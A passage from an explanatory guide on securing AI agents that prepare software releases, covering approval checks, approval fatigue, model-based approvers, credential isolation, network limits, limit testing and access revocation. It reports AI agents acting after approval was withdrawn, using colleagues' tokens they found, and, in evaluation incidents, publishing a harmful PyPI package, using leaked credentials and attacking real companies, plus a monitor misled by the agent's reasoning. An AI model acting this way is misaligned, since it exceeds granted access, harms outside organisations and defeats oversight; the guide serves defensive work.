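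Suppose one maintainer approves version 3.0.0 when the bug list is at revision 7. A customer then reports that the new version loses data, which brings the list to revision 8. A second maintainer reads revision 8, approves the same file, then withdraws their own approval. The first maintainer hasn't seen the report.

| Approval | Live? | Based on the current bug list? |
|---|---|---|
| First maintainer | Yes | No, revision 7 |
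| Second maintainer | No, withdrawn | Yes, revision 8 |

A careless service checks the columns separately. It finds a live approval for the file, then finds an approval based on revision 8, and publishes. Each piece of evidence is genuine, but no maintainer currently approves a release with the data-loss bug in it. The careless rule and the correct one differ only in their order:

Careless: for every condition, there is an approval that meets it.

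Correct: there is an approval that meets every condition.

To enforce the correct rule, the service requires each piece of evidence to carry the identifier of its approval, and it refuses any combination of evidence from different approvals. If the first maintainer reads revision 8 and approves again, that new approval is enough, whatever happened to the others. Santos-Grueiro found evidence mixed across approvals only in constructed tests, and none of the 17 advisories describes it.

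The service also has to check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. If it checks first and publishes a second later, a maintainer can withdraw the approval in between and the change will still go through. A single step is simple when one database holds both the approval and the data being changed. When separate services hold them, the approval service can issue a single-use permit for the exact action, which the other service uses up as it makes the change. An unused permit stays valid until it expires, even if the maintainer withdraws the approval, so its lifetime should be a few seconds.

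The company can build this into its own update server and database. It does not run npm or PyPI, so the best it can do there is have the release job check all five conditions just before submitting the package, which will not catch an approval withdrawn after the check.

### Experiments with withdrawn approvals

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice when they have lost permission. In 18 tasks, an agent read records, prepared a change and made it. Its instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the facts behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those facts. The agent received a notice, had a tool to check the status, or got no signal.

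The table shows how often each model finished the task with a change it was no longer allowed to make. There were 36 runs in each cell, but Fable's figures leave out the runs that Anthropic's safety filter refused.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
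| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The first column is a partly unfair measure of the models, because in many of those runs no tool could have revealed the change. But in 14 of each model's runs, the agent could have learned of the change by rereading the record. GPT still acted without permission in 8 of those runs, and Sonnet in 9. Notices worked well for the three most capable models, but an owner can withdraw an approval after the agent's last check, when it is too late for a notice to reach the agent.

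In another experiment, which resembles the invented release, agents fixed old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then tested, committed and published the result. GPT, Fable and Sonnet made 12 attempts to publish to production after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. The code passed its tests each time. An endpoint that checked only the repository's state accepted all 12 attempts, while one that also checked the approval accepted none.

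Both results follow from how Santos-Grueiro built the endpoints, so the agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In 11 of the 12 protected runs, they published to a staging area for which they had separate approval, and in the other they stopped. The instructions had named staging as the fallback, so agents without such an instruction may behave differently.

Ordinary measures of success don't show whether an action was still approved when it took effect. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and withdrew it just before the first change. The official scoring gave the unauthorized changes full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

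The check adds almost no time. Choosing a complete justification took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on average than a simpler check of the same evidence, out of 47 to 57 milliseconds for the full request. Simultaneous changes to the same record are a bigger problem. When 16 requests arrived together, one succeeded and the other 15 failed, because the successful request had changed the version specified in the other approvals. Such conflicts would hardly affect a company that releases once a month.

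These guarantees hold only if the company lists every fact that matters and no request can bypass the service. If the conditions leave out the bug list, the service will publish a version that loses data and record a valid approval for it.

### Approval fatigue

Even a service that enforces approvals perfectly relies on a person to review each request carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company later gave a figure of 97%. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, so the rates alone don't show that users were careless.

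For an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better with their own data. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace these prompts.

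*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 80 of its 290 user-reported incidents to people who had approved everything in advance, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

Asking for approval more often can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can lead to a worse outcome. This result comes from a model of a reviewer who tires, not from a study of people, but the tester figures are consistent with it. A reviewer like Anthropic's testers has about a 17% chance of catching a day's one dangerous request if it is among the first five prompts, and about a 5% chance if it comes after hundreds of harmless ones.

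Letting people write their own rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the second group blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity.

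Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through under the rules, participants had approved 133 when asked. A "never" rule, like the ban on publishing and signing in the preparation job, would have blocked those actions without asking them.

Some evidence suggests that people read more carefully when a decision is rare and easy to follow. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger. Still, a maintainer who gets one readable release request a month is better placed to review it carefully than a developer who has already answered dozens of prompts that day.

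### A model as the approver

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks the agent's actions. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. By November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The agent can read files and edit the project without a check. For most other actions, a classifier reviews the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which could contain planted instructions. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever was flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20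 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, most of which the testers had approved. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and they blocked six that it missed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so adding a tired reviewer to the classifier would have gained about half a percentage point.

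Anthropic's earlier tests are more relevant to the invented release. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" had not agreed to have the branch's history overwritten.

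"Get the 3.0 release ready" could be mistaken for consent to a release. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode with similarly unclear requests. Yan also cites AmPermBench, a test with deliberately ambiguous prompts, in which automated permission systems missed some of the actions that went too far.

An automated approver can judge a command better if it sees what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which runs each command in a copy of the agent's container that has no network access. Caper records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it tried to make. A model then compares this record with the user's task. If the model approves the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the container and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

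One of their cases resembles the invented release. A user asked an agent to migrate a database with `make migrate`, which also drops three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's record showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and its model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

Wu and colleagues also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file, and paired each with a matching task whose tool was safe. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 62.7% with auto mode. Caper blocked 1% of the safe tasks. When the model had to predict the effects instead of observing them, it prevented slightly more harm but blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so these results don't describe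 the version Anthropic's customers use.

Caper can't do a trial run of a publication, because the package would have to leave the container. No classifier can tell from the command or its effects whether the company wants to release version 3.0 this week, either.

The company should therefore use an automated approver for the hundreds of commands in the preparation job, because people are bad at reviewing that many and most damage stays in the container. A maintainer should approve the release. Anthropic likewise recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. A model can also check the release, as long as it can only refuse it.

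### Alternatives to approval

For some actions, another limit works better than a question or makes one unnecessary.

| Control | Better than an approval when | Does little when |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Nobody needs the result soon and someone reads the notices | Nobody looks before it ends |
| Soft deletion | The data has not left the company | The action publishes or discloses something |
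| Staged rollout | Faults appear only in use | The change affects a shared system |
| Spending or volume cap | The agent repeats many small actions | A single action causes the harm |
| Two-person release | The action is rare and permanent | The second person relies on the first |

With a waiting period, the system announces an action and carries it out later unless someone objects. This works well for cancelling an unused account or a key, and Amazon's key service already enforces a waiting period. The weakness is that silence counts as agreement. If the agent submits version 3.0 on Friday evening with a 24-hour wait, customers get it on Saturday, before the manager is back at work. A wait is also bad for urgent security fixes, because customers stay exposed until it ends.

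Soft deletion makes data unavailable immediately but erases it later. This is often better than delaying the deletion, because programs that need the data fail at once and somebody investigates while it can still be recovered. Soft deletion only provides this protection if the credential that deletes the data cannot also erase it early. For databases and storage volumes, soft deletion is usually better than an approval prompt, because the data can be recovered even if everyone misunderstood what the agent was deleting.

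Operators shouldn't rely on the agent to undo its own damage. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent what its command changed and lets it undo the changes. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm. Undoing a change also can't bring back a secret the command has already sent elsewhere.

In a staged rollout, the update server offers a new version to a small share of customers, then to more only if few problems appear. If the company has 100,000 customers and starts with 1%, the mistaken release reaches 1,000 of them. Staged rollout is the best protection against faults that no reviewer would find by reading the code. It wouldn't have helped with the conversion script, which changed a database that all customers share. The company should keep changes to shared data out of a staged release until both versions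 can work with them.

Caps suit actions that are harmless one at a time, such as sending an email, renting a server or deleting a test account. A person asked to approve each one would soon stop reading the requests. The service should keep the count for the whole job, including sub-agents, because an agent could otherwise stay within the cap on every call and still exceed it in total. Few systems do this well. Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

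Two-person release is for the few actions that none of the other controls can make safe, such as publishing a package that strangers install automatically. It mainly stops a thief who takes over one maintainer's account, as happened with keyv, from releasing anything alone.

A second approver helps less against inattention. If each of two people independently caught 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, together they would catch about 25%. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because each may assume that the other has checked carefully. The company should ask each approver to check something different. One maintainer can check the file, the tests and the changes since the last release, while the manager confirms that she wants version 3.0 released.

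## Stopping the agent from using credentials it was never given

Requiring approval for a release protects it only if the agent has no other way to publish. So far the company has narrowed only the credentials it issues to the agent. An agent that is refused may instead use a colleague's token, a session somebody left logged in, or an account it registers itself, and a service accepts these like any other valid login.

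In the invented company, the agent preparing version 3.0 might try to publish to npm and fail because its container holds no npm credential. If it can read a shared team folder, it may find a token a maintainer saved there months ago and publish with that. npm would then list the maintainer as the publisher. If the agent finds no token, it could open a new npm account. That account couldn't publish under the library's name, which is reserved for its maintainers, but it could publish the unfinished code under another name, and anyone could download it.

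### Cases from tests and ordinary work

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how the company tested the model, notes an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings". *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video about the card by Papirus, retells an example from Anthropic's internal testing. Someone asked the model to make a pull request on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched the system, found another person's access token and used that instead of asking for credentials.

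This is a second-hand account of one case, so it doesn't show how often the model does this. But it is believable, because the PocketOS agent, which ran on the same model, also looked for a token when its own credentials failed.

Anthropic has reported related behaviour in other models from 2026. In a September 9 post, it writes that Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. In a training exercise, Claude Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that this was acceptable because it was in a sandbox, as it was. It used similar reasoning to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour in about 0.025% of its training episodes. Most of these episodes came from computer-use tasks where a fault made the intended solution unavailable, and in some the model guessed passwords or reset those of other accounts.

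Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. This general finding is consistent with either a drop in how often models use tokens they find or no change.

### A machine with nobody else's logins

The simplest protection is to run the agent where it can't find any other credentials. Every agent should have its own container and account, as the preparation agent already does. The container should start with an empty home directory and no access to shared folders or a developer's keychain. If the agent needs a browser, it gets a new profile with no logged-in accounts. The company deletes the container after the job.

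Access to an inbox should be limited as carefully as access to a token. Most services confirm new accounts by email, and many let anyone who can read a person's mail reset that person's password. If the company lets its agent read the manager's mailbox to collect feedback on version 3.0, the agent can probably get into most services where she has an account. Giving the agent a separate mailbox that accepts messages only from colleagues avoids this. The agent also shouldn't have a phone number or payment card unless its task needs one.

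Separation doesn't remove every secret, because some are in the material the agent works on. A repository's old commits can contain credentials, and colleagues sometimes paste tokens into bug reports. The company therefore needs a second layer of protection that makes any credential the agent finds useless from the agent's machine.

| What the agent might use | How to keep it out of reach | What stops its use anyway |
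|---|---|---|
| Colleague's token in a shared folder | No shared folders | Broker that discards any credential the agent supplies |
| Token in Git history or a bug report | Revoke it | The same |
| Browser or command-line tool left logged in | New account and browser profile for each job | Network rules that refuse the service |
| Production database password | Separate machine | Database that accepts connections only from the application's servers |
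| New account on a registry | No inbox, phone number or payment card | Blocked sign-up pages and uploads |
| Password reset | No access to people's mail | Second factor on the person's account |

The company can also restrict its employees' npm tokens to the office network's IP addresses. Those tokens would then fail in the agent's container, as long as the container connects from a different address.

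### Limiting outgoing connections

The network rule should start by refusing everything, then list the hosts a job needs. A list of hosts is often too coarse, so the proxy should also check the method and path, as the broker does. For installing public packages, the rules could look like this:

```
default: refuse

allow:
  - host: registry.npmjs.org
    methods: [GET, HEAD]
  - host: pypi.org
    methods: [GET, HEAD]
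    paths: [/simple/*]
  - host: files.pythonhosted.org
    methods: [GET, HEAD]
```

For npm, the rules separate downloads from uploads by HTTP method, as the broker's policy does. PyPI receives uploads on a different host, which the rules leave out. PyPI's sign-up page is on `pypi.org`, which also serves the index that installers read, so the path rule blocks new accounts there. npm's sign-up page is on `www.npmjs.com`, which isn't on the list.

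Download-only rules break some legitimate commands. For example, `npm audit`, which checks a project for known flaws, sends a POST request to the registry, but the company can add a rule allowing such requests to that one address. Download-only rules also don't stop every leak, since a command can put a secret in the address it requests, and whoever runs an allowed host can read it.

An internal mirror simplifies the rules. The agent's container may connect only to the mirror, which fetches approved versions from the public registries and cannot upload to them. The mirror should also reject uploads from the agent, because other teams install from it.

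These limits also help against malicious packages. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes two versions of a Microsoft package that appeared on PyPI on November 17 with code to collect secrets and send them to an outside address. The code also tried to request new cloud tokens. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told the site that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential", so replacing stored passwords isn't enough. He recommends an internal mirror, environments that disappear after each job, credentials that expire within an hour, and blocking outgoing connections that aren't on an approved list.

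The network rules have to cover every machine the agent can use, including those it reaches indirectly. In the preparation job, the agent can edit test scripts that run on GitHub's build machines. If those machines have open internet access, a script can register an account or upload a package from there, even though the agent can't do so from its own container. The company should run tests of unreviewed code on machines with the same network rules as the container.

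Registries can also close their sign-up pages, but that shuts out every new user. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, stopped accepting new accounts for four days in May 2026 after OpenAI's agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages.

### The package Claude Mythos 5 published

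If a network limit is missing and nobody knows it, an agent can reach real systems during a test, as Claude did in Anthropic's own tests. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that six of 141,006 test runs had reached the systems of real organizations. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organizations.

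All of them were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but machines in the exercises did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also didn't limit where Claude could look for the text.

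In the package case, Mythos 5 found credentials within the exercise that gave it access to the real internet by its 30th action. It then decided to publish a harmful package on PyPI, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it. It had no PyPI account, and to open one it spent hundreds of actions trying to get an email address, a phone number and money to pay for the number. It eventually found an email provider that PyPI accepted, and the package went online roughly 1,400 actions into the run.

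Early on, the model had considered whether its environment was real. It wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet it saw was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the organizations that had issued the websites' genuine security certificates, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When outside machines began to install the package, it treated them as part of the exercise.

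PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of their scanners leaked a credential to the package, and Mythos 5 used it to get into that company's live database. Mythos 5 was preparing another package when the session timed out.

The model used two kinds of credential nobody had given it, an account it had registered and a login it had collected. Revoking every Anthropic credential in the test would not have affected either. A rule blocking sign-ups and uploads from every machine in the exercise would have kept the package off PyPI. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every internet path before the tests could have revealed the gap.

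*Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), a newsletter by a journalist who covered the case, supports part of this account by reporting that an outsider had correctly identified the package.

### A fourth incident and an outside review

Anthropic's first review used a model to search the records and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, while collecting records for an independent review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

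| Model | Runs | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after losing access to its target | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one | It continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published the package and used a leaked credential | The session timed out |
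| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an outside system after its target shut down | It stopped after recognising a real company |

The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up when it lost its target, and tried seven more times later in the run, but it had no way to end the task. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the session ended only when the model had used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process.

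METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is investigating all four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and lets METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. For its report on the attack by OpenAI's agents, METR had only partial access to company data, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. METR does not appear to have published findings from the Anthropic investigation yet. Its November 5 report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research is separate work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

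### Will better models solve this?

The July disclosure offered some support for waiting for better models. The oldest of the three models recognised that its target was real and carried on, Mythos 5 talked itself out of believing its target was real, and the newest stopped without being asked. Anthropic said this pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases that were not a controlled comparison.

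The warning was justified. Anthropic later replayed the newest model's run from the point where it had stopped, allowing up to ten more actions each time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of such runs would still be going after about 120 actions. If the decisions were strongly linked, as Anthropic says they may be, the model could continue indefinitely.

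In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, it added that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly labelled evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

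Better evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. The replays began at the point where it was about to commit to the package. Signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test in about 45% of them. Only a plain statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original upload route.

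Newer models do better in Anthropic's simulations, but the trend isn't steady. In the first, Anthropic recreated the hacking exercises and counted runs with a severely harmful action, such as planting a harmful package. In the second, it gave models ordinary software, data and operations work and counted attempts to break out of the sandbox. Models are listed in Anthropic's order, roughly from oldest to newest.

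| Model | Severe harm in hacking exercises | Attempted escapes in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The zero for Mythos 5.1 is encouraging, and the second column is closer to a company's daily work. But Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 4.7 in both tests despite being more capable, so a company that relied on the model's judgement would have got worse results by upgrading.

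One likely cause was a choice Anthropic made in training Mythos 5. It trained one version on tasks where the right response was to accept failure, and another without those tasks. It released the second version, which employees found more usable, and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. Customers can't see such choices when they upgrade.

The rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the test program was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right when they concluded that the tests were simulated. That makes the results hard to apply to real systems, but it also shows how much depends on a model correctly judging whether its environment is real, which Mythos 5 failed to do on the real internet.

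A model that monitors an agent can make the same mistake as the agent. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the package incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar advises companies to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they have shown that their containment prevents it. He still values a model's training and instructions as an additional layer of protection. Containment should come first, because a proxy that blocks uploads to PyPI works whether or not the model thinks PyPI is real.

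Two simple additions to the agent's instructions helped in Anthropic's replays. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. A command for ending an impossible task without penalty worked better. With it, the internal research model gave up every time within four steps of finding that its target had shut down. The invented company can give its agent a similar command to end the preparation job and tell the manager what the agent could not do.

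## Testing the limits and withdrawing access

The invented company's limits depend on settings in GitHub, npm, the broker, the signing service and the database, and any of those settings could be wrong. The company should test the limits before the agent's first real job. It also needs a way to quickly withdraw the agent's access if a limit fails.

### Twelve tests for the release agent

A script runs the tests without a model. The scheduler starts it in the same kind of container and with the same identity as the preparation job, because a developer's laptop would have different credentials and network rules. The tests pass only if every action the job needs succeeds and the receiving service refuses every forbidden one.

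| Test | Call from the agent's container | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Push a commit to `prepare-3.0` | GitHub accepts it |
| 2 | Open a pull request | GitHub accepts it |
| 3 | Install a public package | npm sends the package |
| 4 | Request a test signature | Test machines accept the file; the application's updater rejects it |
| 5 | Push a commit to the main branch | GitHub refuses: protected branch |
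| 6 | Create the tag `v0.0.1-test` | GitHub refuses: protected tag |
| 7 | Change `publish.yml` on `prepare-3.0` | GitHub refuses: no `workflows` permission |
| 8 | Read another of the company's private repositories | GitHub replies "not found" |
| 9 | Upload a library version that is already public | npm refuses: no valid credential |
| 10 | Request a production signature | Signing service refuses: caller not allowed |
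| 11 | Connect to the production database with a valid test account | Database refuses the connection |
| 12 | Cancel the job, then repeat test 1 | Broker refuses to add a token |

The forbidden calls have to be harmless in case one succeeds. The commit in test 5 changes nothing, and the tag in test 6 would start a workflow that waits for a maintainer's approval. Test 9 reuses a published version number, which npm never accepts, so it cannot release anything. If npm returns an error that the version already exists, it has probably accepted a credential, and the test has failed. The script should send this request directly instead of running `npm publish`, which stops on the agent's machine if it finds no login.

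The broker and the network rules normally block most of the forbidden requests before they reach GitHub or npm. The script therefore runs once with everything in place and once with those rules open, to test whether each service refuses the requests on its own. No agent runs in the container during either test. Afterwards, the tester restores the rules and repeats the first run to check that none stayed open.

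The permitted calls also serve as positive controls, as in the Corvic experiments, by showing that the container has a working connection.

### Refusals that do not count

An error counts as a pass only if the credential's limits caused it. GitHub's "not found" in test 8 could also come from a misspelled repository name, so the tester should first check the name by opening the same repository with a developer's login.

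A tester who records only that a request failed may wrongly conclude that the resource is protected, because requests can fail for reasons unrelated to permissions. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* describes an attacking agent whose requests to Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for keys and passwords, failed because they named the wrong version of the interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the same secrets and the right version. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that an attacker Microsoft calls Storm-3168 failed to delete SQL databases because of an unsupported version, although the stolen identity it was using had a role for managing such databases.

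A refusal by the model doesn't show that the limit works either. If the tester asks the agent to publish and it declines, npm receives no request, so the tester doesn't learn whether npm would have blocked it. The model in GitGuardian's discovery test declined to use the credentials it found, but another model, or the same model with a different prompt, might agree to use them, and the limit has to hold in that case too.

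### What a clean run can prove

Repeated tests of a model's behaviour can still be useful, but a small number proves little. If each independent trial has the same chance p of failing, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3.0.

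| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

An agent that declines to publish in all 30 trials could still agree up to 9.5% of the time, or make nine or ten mistaken releases in 100 jobs where something prompts it to publish. This bound applies to real jobs only if the trials resemble them.

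The formula is much less useful for testing a service's permission check. GitHub gives the same response to the same request until someone changes a setting, so 300 repetitions of test 6 are hardly better evidence than one. The tester learns more by trying other ways of getting the same result. A program can create a tag with a git push, through GitHub's API or by creating a release, and the tester should try all three.

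Each identity token that a build job sends to PyPI has a number that PyPI should accept only once. PyPI enforces this by keeping a record of used numbers, but an audit published by PyPI (2026) found that the record expired before PyPI stopped accepting the token. A token could therefore have been reused in the short gap just after its stated expiry, even though reusing it immediately would have failed.

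### Decoys, logs and unused rights

A decoy credential looks real but has no rights, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. False alarms are rare because no task needs the decoy. The company could put one decoy in an old commit and another in the container's home directory, with different values so that the alarm shows which one the agent used. This would catch an agent that looks for another token after a refusal, as the PocketOS agent did. The broker discards any credential the agent supplies, so it has to recognise the decoys and raise the alarm itself.

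Microsoft says decoys also reduced the attack traffic reaching real systems, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). In Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that tools like ARTEX "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they find, but warns that future tools may be stealthier. A decoy raises an alert only if it is used, so the model in GitGuardian's test would not have triggered one.

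The company's logs should tie every call to an agent, a task and, where the action needed one, an approver. An entry for a release could look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-07T10:04:31Z",
  "caller": "release-job",
  "prepared_by": "prepare-release-agent",
  "task": "release-3.0",
  "requested_by": "manager",
  "approver": "maintainer-2",
  "action": "publish library 3.0.0 to npm",
  "file_hash": "sha256:7c1e...",
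  "decision": "allowed"
}
```

Alerts on failed logins aren't enough, because logins with a stolen credential succeed. Microsoft recommends watching for one source that logs in as several applications, or one application that requests tokens for several services in a short time. Alerts also have to cover forgotten systems. In November, a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and broke into an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a developer platform company. The tool accepted a predictable credential meant for local development, and the company's monitoring did not flag the activity.

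The log should go to a separate account that neither the agent nor repository administrators can change. It shouldn't store full replies from services or models, because they can contain tokens. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that Claude Code sometimes puts a user's GitHub token in a reply.

The company should review the record of unused rights every month. If the agent hasn't used a right in its last 20 preparation jobs, the company should remove it and see whether anything breaks. Leaving an unused right in place is risky. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* briefly describes an intrusion that began with an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours. Rights that are rarely used but necessary, such as permission to restore a backup, need a named owner and their own test.

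The tests should run every night and whenever someone changes a tool, workflow or policy. A new tool also needs new tests, since it may offer a route that the existing tests do not cover.

Several signs suggest that the limits are decaying:

- Two jobs share a token, or a person and a job do, which brings back the problems of a borrowed login.
- An emergency exception has no end date, or is still open after it.
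- Someone widened the agent's rights soon after a refusal without changing the written policy.
- A test keeps failing and someone has switched it off.
- Nobody knows who owns a credential or which programs need it.
- The log no longer shows any refusals. The agent may be behaving better, but it may also have gained rights, or the logging may have stopped. The nightly tests should always leave some refusals in the log.

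### Withdrawing access in order

If a decoy raises an alarm or a forbidden call succeeds, the company should withdraw the agent's access in this order:

| Step | For the release agent | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent | Freeze its container and cancel its job | The log shows no new calls |
| 2. Block new tokens | Make the issuer refuse the agent, and suspend its GitHub App | A request for a new token fails |
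| 3. Revoke sessions | Cancel its existing GitHub, cloud and broker tokens | Each old token fails from another machine |
| 4. Rotate secrets | Replace the App's private key and anything the container could read | The old secrets fail and other jobs still work |
| 5. Check the results | Compare releases, signatures, accounts and permissions with the company's records | Every change has a known reason |

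Blocking new tokens comes before revoking old ones because an agent that can still request tokens would replace the revoked ones. Rotation comes later because someone first has to find out which programs depend on each secret, or replacing it may cause an outage.

Freezing the container preserves evidence that deleting it would destroy. According to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, the FBI advises companies to save login records and technical evidence before revoking credentials, but not to delay urgent containment. Keeping a log in a separate account makes it easier to preserve evidence without delaying containment.

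AWS can't revoke an individual temporary key, but a company can add a rule to the key's role that blocks every session started before a chosen time. A package registry can also revoke the tokens it issued. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) describes how an administrator invalidated every affected token after attackers stole some from build workflows. The attackers do not appear to have used the stolen tokens on PyPI.

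The last step should include comparing each registry with the build system's records. StepSecurity examined three malicious versions of a Microsoft package for Azure that an attacker had uploaded directly to PyPI. None had a matching tag, release or build run on GitHub, so this comparison would have exposed all three. For signed files, the company has to check the signing service's log and decide whether to revoke a certificate.

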